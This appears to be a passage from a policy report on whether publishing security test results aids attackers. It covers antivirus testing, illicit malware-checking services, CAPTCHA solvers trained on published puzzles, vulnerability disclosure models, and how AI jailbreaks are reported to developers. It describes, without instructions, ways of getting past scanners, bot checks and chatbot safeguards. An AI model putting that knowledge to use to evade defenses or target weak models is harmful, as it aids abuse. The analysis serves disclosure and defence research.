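Testers and companies founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, the year after the Reykjavik meeting. Three of its nine principles are that tests must not endanger the public, that testers must take care to check whether their samples are malicious, and that results should be statistically valid. Harley, a supporter, points out that AMTSO can't decide who may test and doesn't prescribe methods. Membership doesn't certify a laboratory's work, although at least one review site has implied that it does.

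The better laboratories moved to "real-world" tests, which try to reproduce everyday threats, such as malicious websites, and test all of a product's layers of protection together. Large independent testers now collect their own malware for comparisons. They check the samples before the test, and companies can dispute them only afterward. Corrons and Zwienenberg think "real-world" tests give companies a reason to spend money on protecting people, but they add that some of the scenarios exist only in a tester's laboratory.

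Fresh samples make it hard for companies to prepare detections for a test in advance, but modern products gave them a new way to recognize when they are being tested. Most products consult their maker's servers while they run, so a company can see which computer is connecting, which files are on it and which sites it visits. Corrons and Zwienenberg warn that a company could identify a laboratory's machine and add detections for that machine alone, and that honest results now depend on each company's good faith.

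A tester can also make new malware. In 2006, the American magazine *Consumer Reports* had a contractor, ISE, create new variants of known viruses, and the antivirus industry objected strongly. The industry usually objected to creating malware on ethical grounds and because the malware might escape. Harley thinks a technical objection deserved more attention. An altered virus may no longer work, and a product that ignores a broken file is behaving correctly, but the test would count this as a failure.

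Harley's objection is sound, but a tester could meet it by running each variant in isolation and discarding those that do nothing harmful. The risk of escape is harder to remove. The magazine's aim was also reasonable, because criminals alter their malware to get past scanners, and a test made up of old files can't show how well a product handles those changes. Retrospective testing can partly show this without creating new malware. So can testing with files collected on the day they appear, since their writers may already have altered them to evade the products on sale.

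### How malware writers checked their work

Before sending a file to anyone, a malware writer wants to know whether antivirus programs will detect it. Ordinary scanning websites, such as VirusTotal, scan a file with many companies' detection engines at once, but they share uploaded files with those companies. A malware writer who uploads a new file there helps the companies detect it.

Illicit services removed that risk. Scan4You let customers check files against many antivirus products and promised not to pass anything on. The U.S. Department of Justice contrasted this with legitimate scanners when a jury convicted Ruslans Bondars, one of Scan4You's operators, in 2018. Bondars, who lived in Latvia, received 14 years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*). Customers had used the service to improve malware,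 including some used in the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018). Bondars argued that the service had legal uses and that he wasn't responsible for the illegal ones.

Police in several countries took down a similar service, AVCheck, on May 27, 2025. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes it as one of the largest of its kind in the world. American authorities seized its domain and three others, including sites that sold crypting, which disguises malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to detect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* says criminals used crypting together with services like AVCheck.

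Court filings suggest that criminals used these sites widely. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that the sites had served criminals for more than a decade. Crypting services in general are widely advertised on criminal forums and cost $15 to $1,000, depending on how many times a customer wants to test the malware. The FBI linked Cryptor.biz, one of the crypting sites, to at least 37 other investigations. It also found that someone directly involved in developing Ryuk, a program that locks victims' files for ransom, had accounts at several checking and crypting services.

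Some serious attackers tested their malware directly against the products, which gave them better information than any published table could. By scanning a file privately, they could see which products would catch it that day, then change it and check again. A VB100 result showed only whether a product had caught a set of older viruses some time earlier.

Malware writers may still have used the rankings. An AVCheck customer could also have read Virus Bulletin, and the police and court accounts don't cover how customers chose which products to worry about. To show that a ranking helped attackers, a researcher would need something like criminals' messages mentioning it, or a rise in malware that evades a product soon after it scored poorly, with no similar rise for equally popular products that scored well. The police records show only that these attackers had a better source, which makes the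 published tables less likely to have mattered much to them.

Another reason to expect little harm from antivirus rankings is that someone who sends malware to thousands of people can't choose which antivirus products they use. The sender wants to get past as many products as possible, so the popular ones matter most, whatever their rank. Someone trying to misuse a chatbot can usually choose which one to attack, so a ranking that identifies the weakest helps them more than an antivirus ranking helps a malware writer. The antivirus record is therefore reassuring mainly about rankings of defenses that attackers can't choose.

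### Companies that stay away

Public testing depends on companies' cooperation more than readers of the tables may realize. Corrons and Zwienenberg quote a well-known tester whom companies had threatened to sue for publishing results or for refusing to make them more favorable. Harley describes license terms that forbid publishing test results without permission, and companies that refused to license their products to certain testers.

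Large companies can also decline to take part. MITRE, an American nonprofit organization, tests security products by imitating the methods of known hacking groups, and publishes what each product detected without naming a winner. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of its 2025 round for large organizations' products, saying they wanted to put their resources into their own products and customers. Preparing for a demanding test takes skilled staff away from other work, but a company that expected a poor result could give the same reason. Harley's suggestion for testers who can't get a license would also work here. They could publish the fact that the company declined and let readers draw their own conclusions.

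## Whether CAPTCHA solvers learned from what was published

CAPTCHAs are a more direct test than antivirus software of whether published material helps attackers, because many CAPTCHA solvers are built by researchers who report which public puzzles they used. These researchers have mostly published puzzles and solvers' scores, and have rarely ranked CAPTCHA vendors. But a table of how often programs solve each type of puzzle also ranks the puzzles by strength, and both websites and attackers can use that ranking.

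### The bargain behind the first CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The computer scientists who set out the idea in 2003 wanted each test to depend on a problem that artificial intelligence hadn't solved, such as reading badly distorted words. By "Public", they meant that anyone should be able to learn how a test made its puzzles. As in Kerckhoffs' principle for ciphers, the test should still be hard for a program to pass when its design is known.

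"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" (2003) described CAPTCHAs as a win-win situation. If nobody can write a program that passes, websites have a way to tell people from machines. If somebody can, they have solved an open problem in AI. The paper expressed the hope that attacks on CAPTCHAs would advance AI, much as research in cryptography had led to better methods of factoring large numbers.

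A CAPTCHA is useful to science whether or not programs can pass it, but it protects a website only while they can't. Once a program can pass, researchers have a result to publish and the website has to deal with automated sign-ups, so the people who benefit from a break are usually not the ones it harms.

Researchers don't always learn something about vision or language when a CAPTCHA is broken, because an attacker may get past it without solving the AI problem it poses. If a badly designed system repeats its puzzles, a program can reuse old answers. An attacker can also pay people to solve the puzzles.

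### Distorted text, picture grids and hidden checks

In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, Mori and Malik (2003) described a program that correctly read EZ-Gimpy, a distorted word Yahoo used to screen out bots, 92% of the time. A harder version, Gimpy, required three words from a cluttered picture, and the program found them 33% of the time. The program used general object-recognition methods, and the same basic ideas had also worked for finding people in pictures and matching handwritten digits. Mori and Malik called CAPTCHAs "excellent test sets" because the clutter was there to confuse programs.

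For Yahoo the result was simply bad news. Even the 33% rate would have been a problem for a website that allowed retries.

Other researchers broke many more text puzzles over the next decade, including ones that Microsoft and Yahoo were using in 2008. In 2011 Elie Bursztein and colleagues tested fifteen schemes from real websites and defeated most of them. In 2013 and 2014, Google found that a neural network it had developed to read house numbers in street photographs could also read the hardest distorted text in its own CAPTCHA almost perfectly. Google hadn't needed a public collection of CAPTCHAs to achieve this.

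*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes how websites responded by moving from text to grids of photographs, in which a user might have to pick out every traffic light. When vision models learned to do that, companies such as Arkose Labs introduced game-like puzzles that involved rotating objects or matching icons.

Companies also began to use signals that users don't see, such as how the mouse moves and what the browser reveals about the device. From 2014, many users of Google's CAPTCHA only had to tick a box, and saw a puzzle only if the hidden checks were inconclusive. Cloudflare's Turnstile avoids image recognition altogether, according to the United Nations University. Hidden checks departed from the "Public" in CAPTCHA's original name, because a company can keep its rules for judging behavior secret, while anybody who loads a page can copy its puzzle.

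### From benchmarks to training sets

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) introduced a public test for AI agents that use a web browser, with 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as adding up dice, sliding a missing piece into a picture and clicking icons in a given order. Commercial puzzles weren't available as open data, so human designers or an image generator made the pictures. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and people solved 93.3%. Each agent tried one puzzle of each type, so a single puzzle could change its score by about five percentage points.

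A gap of 53 points looks reassuring for websites, but a bot can keep retrying the types it sometimes solves.

Luo and colleagues wanted to help developers build agents that can shop or fill in forms without getting stuck at a CAPTCHA, so they treated each solved puzzle as progress, even though it is a failure for the website that relies on the puzzle. The operator of a defense leaderboard, by contrast, hopes that the attacks will fail.

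Open CaptchaWorld was too small to train a solver on, but larger collections soon followed. In June 2025, *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 20 puzzle types and more than 180,000 training examples. Models trained on these examples solved over 96% of the puzzles in some simple types but less than 3% in the two hardest, where people solved about 80%.

In May 2026 a group led from Alibaba added 16,000 training examples of eight types. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaptchaMind* that they built the set because Open CaptchaWorld and similar benchmarks were only for evaluation and had too little data for training. Their solver passed 82.9% of its test puzzles.

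The clearest case is *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026), which used Open CaptchaWorld's 20 puzzle types to make 50,000 new puzzles and released them with worked solutions and a trained solver. The solver started as a small general model that passed 11.4% of the test puzzles. Training raised its pass rate to 70.5%, and a further stage raised it to 71.7%. People passed 94.1%.

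So within 16 months, a list of puzzle types that researchers had published to measure agents became the plan for a training set.

### How much the published puzzles helped

The rise from 11.4% exaggerates what the solver learned about puzzles. The untrained model usually failed because it never submitted an answer. It averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types where the page submits automatically, but never did better than 0.5% on any of the other sixteen. After training, it submitted an answer 96.8% of the time. A fairer starting point might be the best of six other small models that their developers had already trained to operate a computer. That model had a pass rate of 35.2%, which would make the gain about 36 points instead of 60.

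Large commercial models did nearly as well without this training. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 69.2%. Attackers could therefore already pay to use models with a similar ability. The training set put that ability, for these 20 types, into a small model that anybody can download and run without a commercial provider watching for abuse.

Earlier scores help separate general progress from the effect of the published puzzles. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 18 of Open CaptchaWorld's puzzle types and found six that nearly all the models failed. The next table compares GPT-5's scores on those six with later results from Zhang, Fan and colleagues, who tested three commercial models as well as their own.

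| Type of puzzle | GPT-5, earlier test | Best of three commercial models, 2026 | Small model trained on published puzzles | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click icons in order | 10% | 81.5% | 90.1% | 97.5% |
| Mark the end of a path | 15% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 100% |
| Match a direction | 0% | 70.0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Click the largest region | 20% | 37.5% | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Select the squares an object covers | 30% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 73.5% |
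| Add up dice | 0% | 22.5% | 7.3% | 83.0% |

The two tests used different pictures and different ways of entering answers, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. The large ones suggest that general models had caught up on the first three types by themselves. Training on published puzzles produced scores more than 20 points above the best commercial model's on two types, matching a direction and finding the largest region. It helped little on the last two types, which every model still failed most of the time.

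Commercial developers may have trained their models on public CAPTCHA puzzles too. If they did, publication would also explain some of what looks like general progress. This can't be determined from the scores without the companies' training data.

The benefit of training also shrank on unfamiliar puzzles. The solver from CaptchaArena passed 71.7% of new puzzles from its own collection and 51.0% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld, which have the same types but different pictures and layouts. It passed 20.0% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types based on real websites, none of which were in its training set. In this case, the attacker's program had overfitted to the published material, which made websites using other puzzles safer.

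The solver from Alibaba held up better outside its own collection. It passed 71.0% of 100 puzzles that Wang, Liu and colleagues copied from live CAPTCHA services. They had modeled their eight synthetic types on commercial puzzles so closely that 50 volunteers trying to tell the two apart were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. An artificial training set can therefore help against deployed puzzles if it covers the same types. Solving the puzzle may still not get a bot through, because the test used only still pictures and a real website could also check how the visitor behaves.

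### People who solve puzzles for money

Attackers could get past CAPTCHAs long before any of these training sets existed, by using commercial services that pay people to solve the puzzles. These services weaken the case against publication, as illicit scanning services did for malware. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which human solvers were right on the first try about 80% to 90% of the time, took between a few seconds and tens of seconds, and cost from half a cent to two cents per puzzle, or $50 to $200 for 10,000 puzzles.

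For the CAPTCHA types that models solved easily, GPT-5's expected cost per success was under 10 cents. An attacker who replaced human workers with GPT-5 might not have saved any money. The solving services have begun to combine models with human labor, which suggests that they find automation useful but doesn't show that they used the published puzzles.

A free solver could still matter if it made attacks much cheaper. CAPTCHAs mostly work by making abuse more expensive, so a website that was unprofitable to attack at one cent per puzzle might become profitable at a tenth of a cent. Zhang, Fan and colleagues don't give a cost per solved puzzle, so nobody can tell whether their release made any website newly profitable to attack.

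### When companies change the puzzle

Unlike most defenders in this report, a CAPTCHA company can replace its whole test overnight without asking users to install anything. hCaptcha, which sells a widely used CAPTCHA, claims that it uses many kinds of challenge at once and quickly discards or updates any that bots begin to solve. If so, a solver trained on last month's puzzles would be of little use.

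This strategy works against specialized solvers. Qi, He and colleagues explain in *VIPER Strike* that solvers built around fixed templates fail when the layout changes. The CaptchaArena solver's weak results on unfamiliar CAPTCHA types are consistent with this.

It works less well against solvers based on general models. Teoh, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (USENIX Security 2025). Their solver, Halligan, uses a general vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and instructions, and had no training on particular types of CAPTCHA. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 commercial types. The CaptchaArena solver later scored 20.0% on the same puzzles. The two tests had different rules, but the threefold difference suggests that a capable general model was more useful against real puzzle types than training on someone else's collection.

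Teoh and colleagues built both Halligan and the collection of puzzles, so they might have unintentionally fitted one to the other. A second test makes that less likely. For 30 days, Halligan worked on puzzles that customers had sent to a paid human-solving service, and it solved 70.6% of them on average. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reports that 17 of the 26 types in this test were not in the original collection, so Halligan's success clearly didn't depend on having seen the types before. The higher score doesn't mean that Halligan does better on new puzzles, because the second set may have been easier.

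In the first test, Halligan's median times for planning and carrying out a solution also added up to about 11 seconds, which is within the range for people, so a website couldn't identify it by speed alone. Its developers released the solver together with the puzzles in June 2025. A working program that handles unfamiliar puzzles probably helps an attacker more than a collection of examples does, because the attacker doesn't have to train anything and the CAPTCHA company can't defeat it just by changing the pictures.

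Changing a CAPTCHA therefore helps most when the new puzzle is hard for general models, so a company needs a way to identify such puzzles.

### Harder tests from the same benchmarks

Public benchmarks inform defenders as well as attackers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used Open CaptchaWorld to work out what the difficult CAPTCHA types had in common. Models often described the right answer in words but couldn't point to it precisely, or recognized objects but miscounted them. Recognizing a familiar object in a grid was easy for them.

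They then redesigned one of the easy types. The original asks the user to select a picture of a particular animal, while the new version asks the user to click on every visible eye of the animal, which requires careful pointing and noticing whether one eye or two can be seen. GPT-5's solve rate fell from over 95% to 0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from over 90% to 23.3%.

This is good evidence that defenders can learn from a published test, but it doesn't show that the new puzzle would work as a CAPTCHA. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that people would find it easy but give no measurements. A click has to land within 15 pixels of the target, which could be a nuisance on a small screen or for somebody with a tremor. The same group's list of difficult puzzle types also dated quickly. They recommended puzzles such as clicking icons in order and marking the end of a path, but the table above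 shows commercial models passing more than 80% of each type by September 2026.

Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Open CaptchaWorld, reported in February 2026 that leading models could now solve two older types of puzzle. The models passed 80% to 90% of those that involve swapping two tiles to complete a line, and 100% of those that ask for a particular animal. To help defenders, the team designed 27 new types that require, for example, following movement over time or folding a box in one's head. The best model passed 5.9% of the new puzzles, compared with 98.8% for people.

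Part of that gap comes from how Liu and colleagues selected the new types. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30% of a trial set and people passed more than 90%. This partly guaranteed low scores for similar models, and the scores are weaker evidence about models trained differently or released later. GPT-5.2 had the best score, but its results for the individual types are consistent with only 8 puzzles solved out of 135. Attempting all 135 cost $3,122, or about $23 per puzzle.

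That price discourages attackers who use GPT-5.2, but not those who use human workers. A puzzle that takes a person 31 seconds and that 98.8% of people pass will not stop a service that pays people to solve puzzles. Hiring people is the cheapest existing attack, and it remains available however well designers exploit the weaknesses of AI models.

The new puzzles also face the problem that defeated the old ones. Software generates 25 of the 27 types along with the correct answers, so a website can have as many new puzzles as it wants. But anybody who can reproduce the generator can make just as many training examples, which is roughly how Wang, Liu and colleagues made theirs. A solver can still learn how to solve a type of puzzle, even though endless variation prevents it from memorizing the answers.

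On balance, publication helped people build solvers. Researchers explicitly reused published puzzle types, and their training raised scores on several of them. The evidence that this helped criminals defeat CAPTCHAs on real websites is much weaker. Criminals could already pay people to solve the puzzles cheaply, commercial models improved without any known use of the training sets, and the trained solver that covered the most types did badly on puzzles from real websites.

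CAPTCHA companies could provide better evidence. hCaptcha discards puzzles that bots have learned to solve, so it must be tracking how often bots solve each type. It could check whether those rates rose faster for the types in a new training set than for equally difficult types outside it.

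## What vulnerability disclosure shows about publishing weaknesses

People who find flaws in software have argued for decades about when to publish them, and researchers have measured some of the effects of publishing. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a system or misuse it. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the software maker's fix.

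Someone who finds a vulnerability has three main options. Under secrecy, the finder tells nobody, or tells only the maker and never publishes. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, whether or not a patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

### Why deadlines arose

People who found a software flaw used to report it to the maker and then wait for a patch, however long it took. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) describes how frustration with slow makers led to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq in the 1990s. People posted flaws there, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them. Supporters argued that users could then protect themselves and that makers would release patches sooner, while opponents argued that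 attackers would learn about flaws before anyone could fix them.

Disclosure deadlines give makers some time but don't let them delay forever. CERT/CC, which passes vulnerability reports from finders to makers, set a 45-day deadline in its 2000 policy, with extensions for difficult cases.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted deadlines for publishing them after its researchers had let software makers choose the date for more than a decade. Under the earlier approach, many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019).

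The team now gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. If there is no fix, the team publishes at the deadline, although it may allow 14 more days when a fix is nearly ready. The deadline is 7 days for flaws that attackers are already using.

Vendors mostly meet these deadlines. Of 1,927 flaws counted between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. It reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and that another began releasing security updates twice as often.

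These figures have no comparison group, so makers might have become faster anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers have prioritized its reports at the expense of those without a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore resemble what happened in antivirus testing, where companies put their effort into whatever the tests measured.

Ashish Arora and colleagues compared immediate publication with coordinated disclosure. According to Ozment's summary, they found that immediate publication made software makers patch sooner and made them more likely to patch at all, but it also increased attacks, so users could still be worse off overall. In a separate model, Arora and colleagues concluded that a coordinator should threaten to publish earlier than the maker would like, because makers patch too slowly without a deadline. Ozment objects that they didn't weigh the harm of early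 publication against the risk that an attacker would find the flaw independently.

In another model he summarizes, by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, the best deadline depends on the flaw, the cost of fixing it and the users. If a flaw affects several makers' products, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will fix it. That is discouraging for AI, where the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models.

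### What an announcement without details tells an attacker

On July 29, 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker. The announcement names the maker and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explained that fixes often stall before they reach users. For example, a chipmaker may finish a patch, but the companies that use its chips may be slow to include it in their own updates. Because of the early notice, those companies know to expect a patch.

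Willis says the notices don't help attackers, because the team withholds exploit code, technical details and anything else that it believes would materially help somebody find the flaw. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed a flaw in "macOS Frameworks" that the team had reported to Apple on October 30. An attacker who was already almost certain that macOS contained an undiscovered flaw learns little from such an entry and still has to search the same code.

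An announcement without details helps attackers more if people had believed the system was sound, because searching for a flaw now looks worthwhile. It also helps them more if it names a small component, or if they can guess which new technique the finder used. Ozment lists shared tools and newly discovered types of flaw among the likely reasons that different people find the same flaw.

Project Zero could test whether its notices help attackers by withholding them for a random selection of flaws. If attackers exploited the announced flaws more often than the others before a patch came out, the notices would probably be the cause.

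### Whether finding flaws reduces harm

The case for finding and publishing flaws assumes that attackers would otherwise have found many of them. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) questions this. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker finds a flaw if its first finder keeps quiet. The private cost is the damage from attacks while only a few attackers know about the flaw, and the public cost is the damage after everybody knows. Many users install patches slowly, so publication leads to the public cost even if a patch comes out the same day. Keeping quiet costs nothing if no attacker finds the flaw, and both costs if one does. Publication therefore reduces the expected damage only if

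*p* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

*p* has to be above about 91% if private attacks would do a tenth as much damage as public ones, and above 50% if they would do equal damage.

Rescorla estimated *p* from the rate at which people found flaws. If finding and fixing flaws uses up the supply, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer. If discoveries continue at the same rate, the supply may be so large that two people will seldom find the same flaw. He found no reliable sign of a decline in any of the four operating systems he examined. He also grouped flaws by the year they had entered the software, and only one of four years showed a clear decline. Even on the most favorable reading of the data, people took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws.

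Secrecy can have value even if attackers eventually find every flaw, because it delays the damage. Rescorla discounted future damage by between 3% and 12% a year, as economists often do. At 3%, secrecy is better unless discovery by an attacker would do at least 12% more damage than publication, and at 12% that threshold rises to about 52%.

Rescorla's model ignores the possibility that publication embarrasses makers into writing better software, because he knew of no good data on it. It also counts every attack through a published flaw as additional damage, although some attackers would otherwise have used a different flaw. Project Zero argues that anyone skilled enough to build a reliable attack from one of its reports could usually have done so without the report. If so, publishing does less harm than the model assumes. Rescorla described his data as being in bad shape and didn't claim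 to have settled the question.

Ozment and Schechter answered him in 2006 with more precise data in *Milk or Wine*. They studied 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security high priority. They searched earlier versions of the code to find when each flaw first appeared, and 62% were already there when the study period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about two-thirds of the older flaws had been found.

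So the supply of undiscovered flaws in OpenBSD did seem to be shrinking, but slowly. Half of the older flaws reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline might reflect less interest in old code. They had also deliberately chosen a system with unusually careful developers. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, added nine years of Firefox browser data, and concluded that both had become more secure.

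Researchers have also measured the chance of rediscovery more directly. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft credited outsiders with finding 182 vulnerabilities. Ozment confirmed that at least two people had independently found 14 of them, or 7.7%, before Microsoft released a patch. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that after a year, outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of the secret flaws in stockpiles.

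These rates show that flaws are rediscovered, but not that publishing them reduces harm. If *p* is 7.7%, publication is worthwhile under Rescorla's formula only when private attacks would do more than 12 times as much damage as public ones. The true value of *p* could be much higher, because Ozment counted only flaws that several people reported while Microsoft was working on a patch. A flaw that nobody reports can stay open for years. At a steady 5.7% a year, the chance that an outsider finds it reaches about 44% after ten years, although the software may be obsolete by then.

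### Attacks before and after publication

Rescorla thought attackers couldn't exploit a secret flaw for long without somebody noticing, and cited an estimate that others find out in about a month. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, found that it often took much longer. They looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has yet disclosed publicly, by searching records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 flaws exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. On average, the attacks had lasted 312 days before disclosure.

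Secrecy hadn't protected the victims of these attacks, but before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Part of that increase arises because Bilge and Dumitras counted different malicious files, and criminals can repackage one exploit in many files. They doubt that repackaging explains the whole rise and think it more likely that other criminals reused exploits that had already worked. Attackers had also found all 18 flaws useful before disclosure, so a typical published flaw may attract less interest.

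*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack after the report. This is better evidence about the effect of publishing details, because both groups of flaws were disclosed in some form. The groups may still have differed in other ways, such as how easy the flaws were to exploit.

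Withholding details is less useful once a patch is public. Project Zero says attackers compare the software before and after the patch and quickly work out what the flaw was. Defenders rarely have time for such analysis, so withholding details at that stage can leave them knowing less than the attackers.

### When disclosure helps defenders more

Swire, a law professor, looked for a rule that would explain why computer experts generally favor openness while armies favor secrecy. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases:

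| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: weigh the two effects |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: publication changes little | Military: keep it secret |

Secrecy helps defenders less when attackers can try many times. Keeping a military base's defenses secret can work well against a first attack, but secrecy works less well for mass-market software, because attackers can easily probe the software repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Swire also expects disclosure to help defenders more when many separate users have to protect themselves, when there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to act.

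For a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers, some of these conditions favor publishing weaknesses and others favor reporting them privately. Attackers can probe the chatbot easily, so keeping its safeguards secret offers limited protection. But the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once, so a private report may be enough to get a weakness fixed. The developer also doesn't have to release a patch for users to install, which attackers could study. Rescorla recognized that his calculation would change if makers could fix flaws without disclosing them, and such a chatbot comes close to that case.

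A model with released weights, the numbers that training produces, is different because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't force them to replace it with a safer version. Many companies may be using the model and would benefit from a warning. But a user who wants harmful answers can keep the old copy, so a better defense doesn't remove the weakness.

### Reporting a jailbreak

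Private reporting works only if the developer has someone to receive and act on the report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that most AI developers don't. Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks in several companies' models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which is behind the AI Security Leaderboard and also tests models for developers.

In August 2026, they wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. To report one related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a rewards program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company then graded the finding by criteria the researcher couldn't see. Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without permission, and OpenAI's agreement covered all findings and communications.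 It was unclear whether a participant could warn another developer whose model had the same weakness.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directed people to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful requests, and received only an automated reply.

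Google justifies its policy by saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers people to use the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried the buttons, which let them report an individual bad answer, but found no way to describe a jailbreak method.

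The disagreement matters for deadlines, because a 90-day limit makes sense if a developer can fix the problem in that time. The adaptive attacks on language-model defenses suggest that a developer may be able to block a reported jailbreak within 90 days and still be vulnerable to many similar ones. A deadline could then produce a long series of narrow fixes. Even so, Google's argument is a better reason to allow more time than to have no reporting channel.

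Anthropic runs a more open channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. The program followed the US government's reported suspension of access to the model days after its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons. That is plausible, but a leaked weapons jailbreak could also do more lasting damage.

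Critics of permanent secrecy about jailbreaks accept that researchers shouldn't publish a working one before the developer has had time to fix it. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes a company's security motives for secrecy from its competitive ones. A permanent ban on describing fixed jailbreaks could serve both, because it might stop attackers from finding variants and would also keep customers from learning how often the safeguards failed.

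Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization, modeled on CERT/CC, that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard and tell every affected developer at the same time. Researchers could publish after a limited period, and the organization would release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

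### Why a ranking is harder to handle than a single flaw

A vulnerability report usually describes one flaw and goes to a developer who can fix it. A ranking compares many systems, and patches can't eliminate low ranks because some system will be last even if every developer improves.

The case for publishing a weak result depends on whether publication gets the weakness fixed sooner. Suppose attackers succeed *r* times a day while a weakness is secret, and publication adds *a* successes a day. The developer takes *S* days to fix the weakness in secret and *P* days after publication. Publication reduces the number of successful attacks if

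(*r* + *a*) × *P* < *r* × *S*.

In a hypothetical example, attackers exploit a weakness 10 times a day. If the weakness stays secret, the developer takes 180 days to fix it, which allows 1,800 successful attacks. If publication doubles the daily rate but shortens the fix to 60 days, attackers succeed 1,200 times. If publication doubles the rate and the fix still takes 180 days, they succeed 3,600 times.

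Released weights may never get a complete fix, so the left side of the formula stays larger for as long as publication attracts extra attacks. A ranking can still help in ways the formula leaves out, since a company choosing a model for customer service can pick a different one or add its own filter. That protects the company's customers but doesn't stop someone from downloading the weakest model to misuse it.

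Attackers also learn more from a ranking than from one of Project Zero's early notices. Everybody expects large programs to have flaws, but few people know which chatbot is the easiest to jailbreak.

Leaderboard operators could borrow the deadline from vulnerability disclosure by giving each developer its results privately, waiting 90 days, testing again and then publishing. The antivirus test of badly formed emails worked much like this and led companies to fix the underlying flaw. To discourage narrow fixes, the second test would need similar attacks that the developers hadn't seen. The operator could also announce at the start which systems it was testing and when the results were due, as Project Zero now does with flaws. Attackers would learn almost nothing from the announcement, and developers would find it harder to have a bad result quietly dropped.

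Publishing how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks would encourage faster responses, but it would also show attackers where a new jailbreak was likely to last longest. Ranking models by the number of jailbreaks reported would be less fair because that number, like the number of flaws found in OpenBSD, depends partly on how hard people look. A developer who made reporting easy and paid well for reports could rank last.

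## Whether keeping the attack set secret helps

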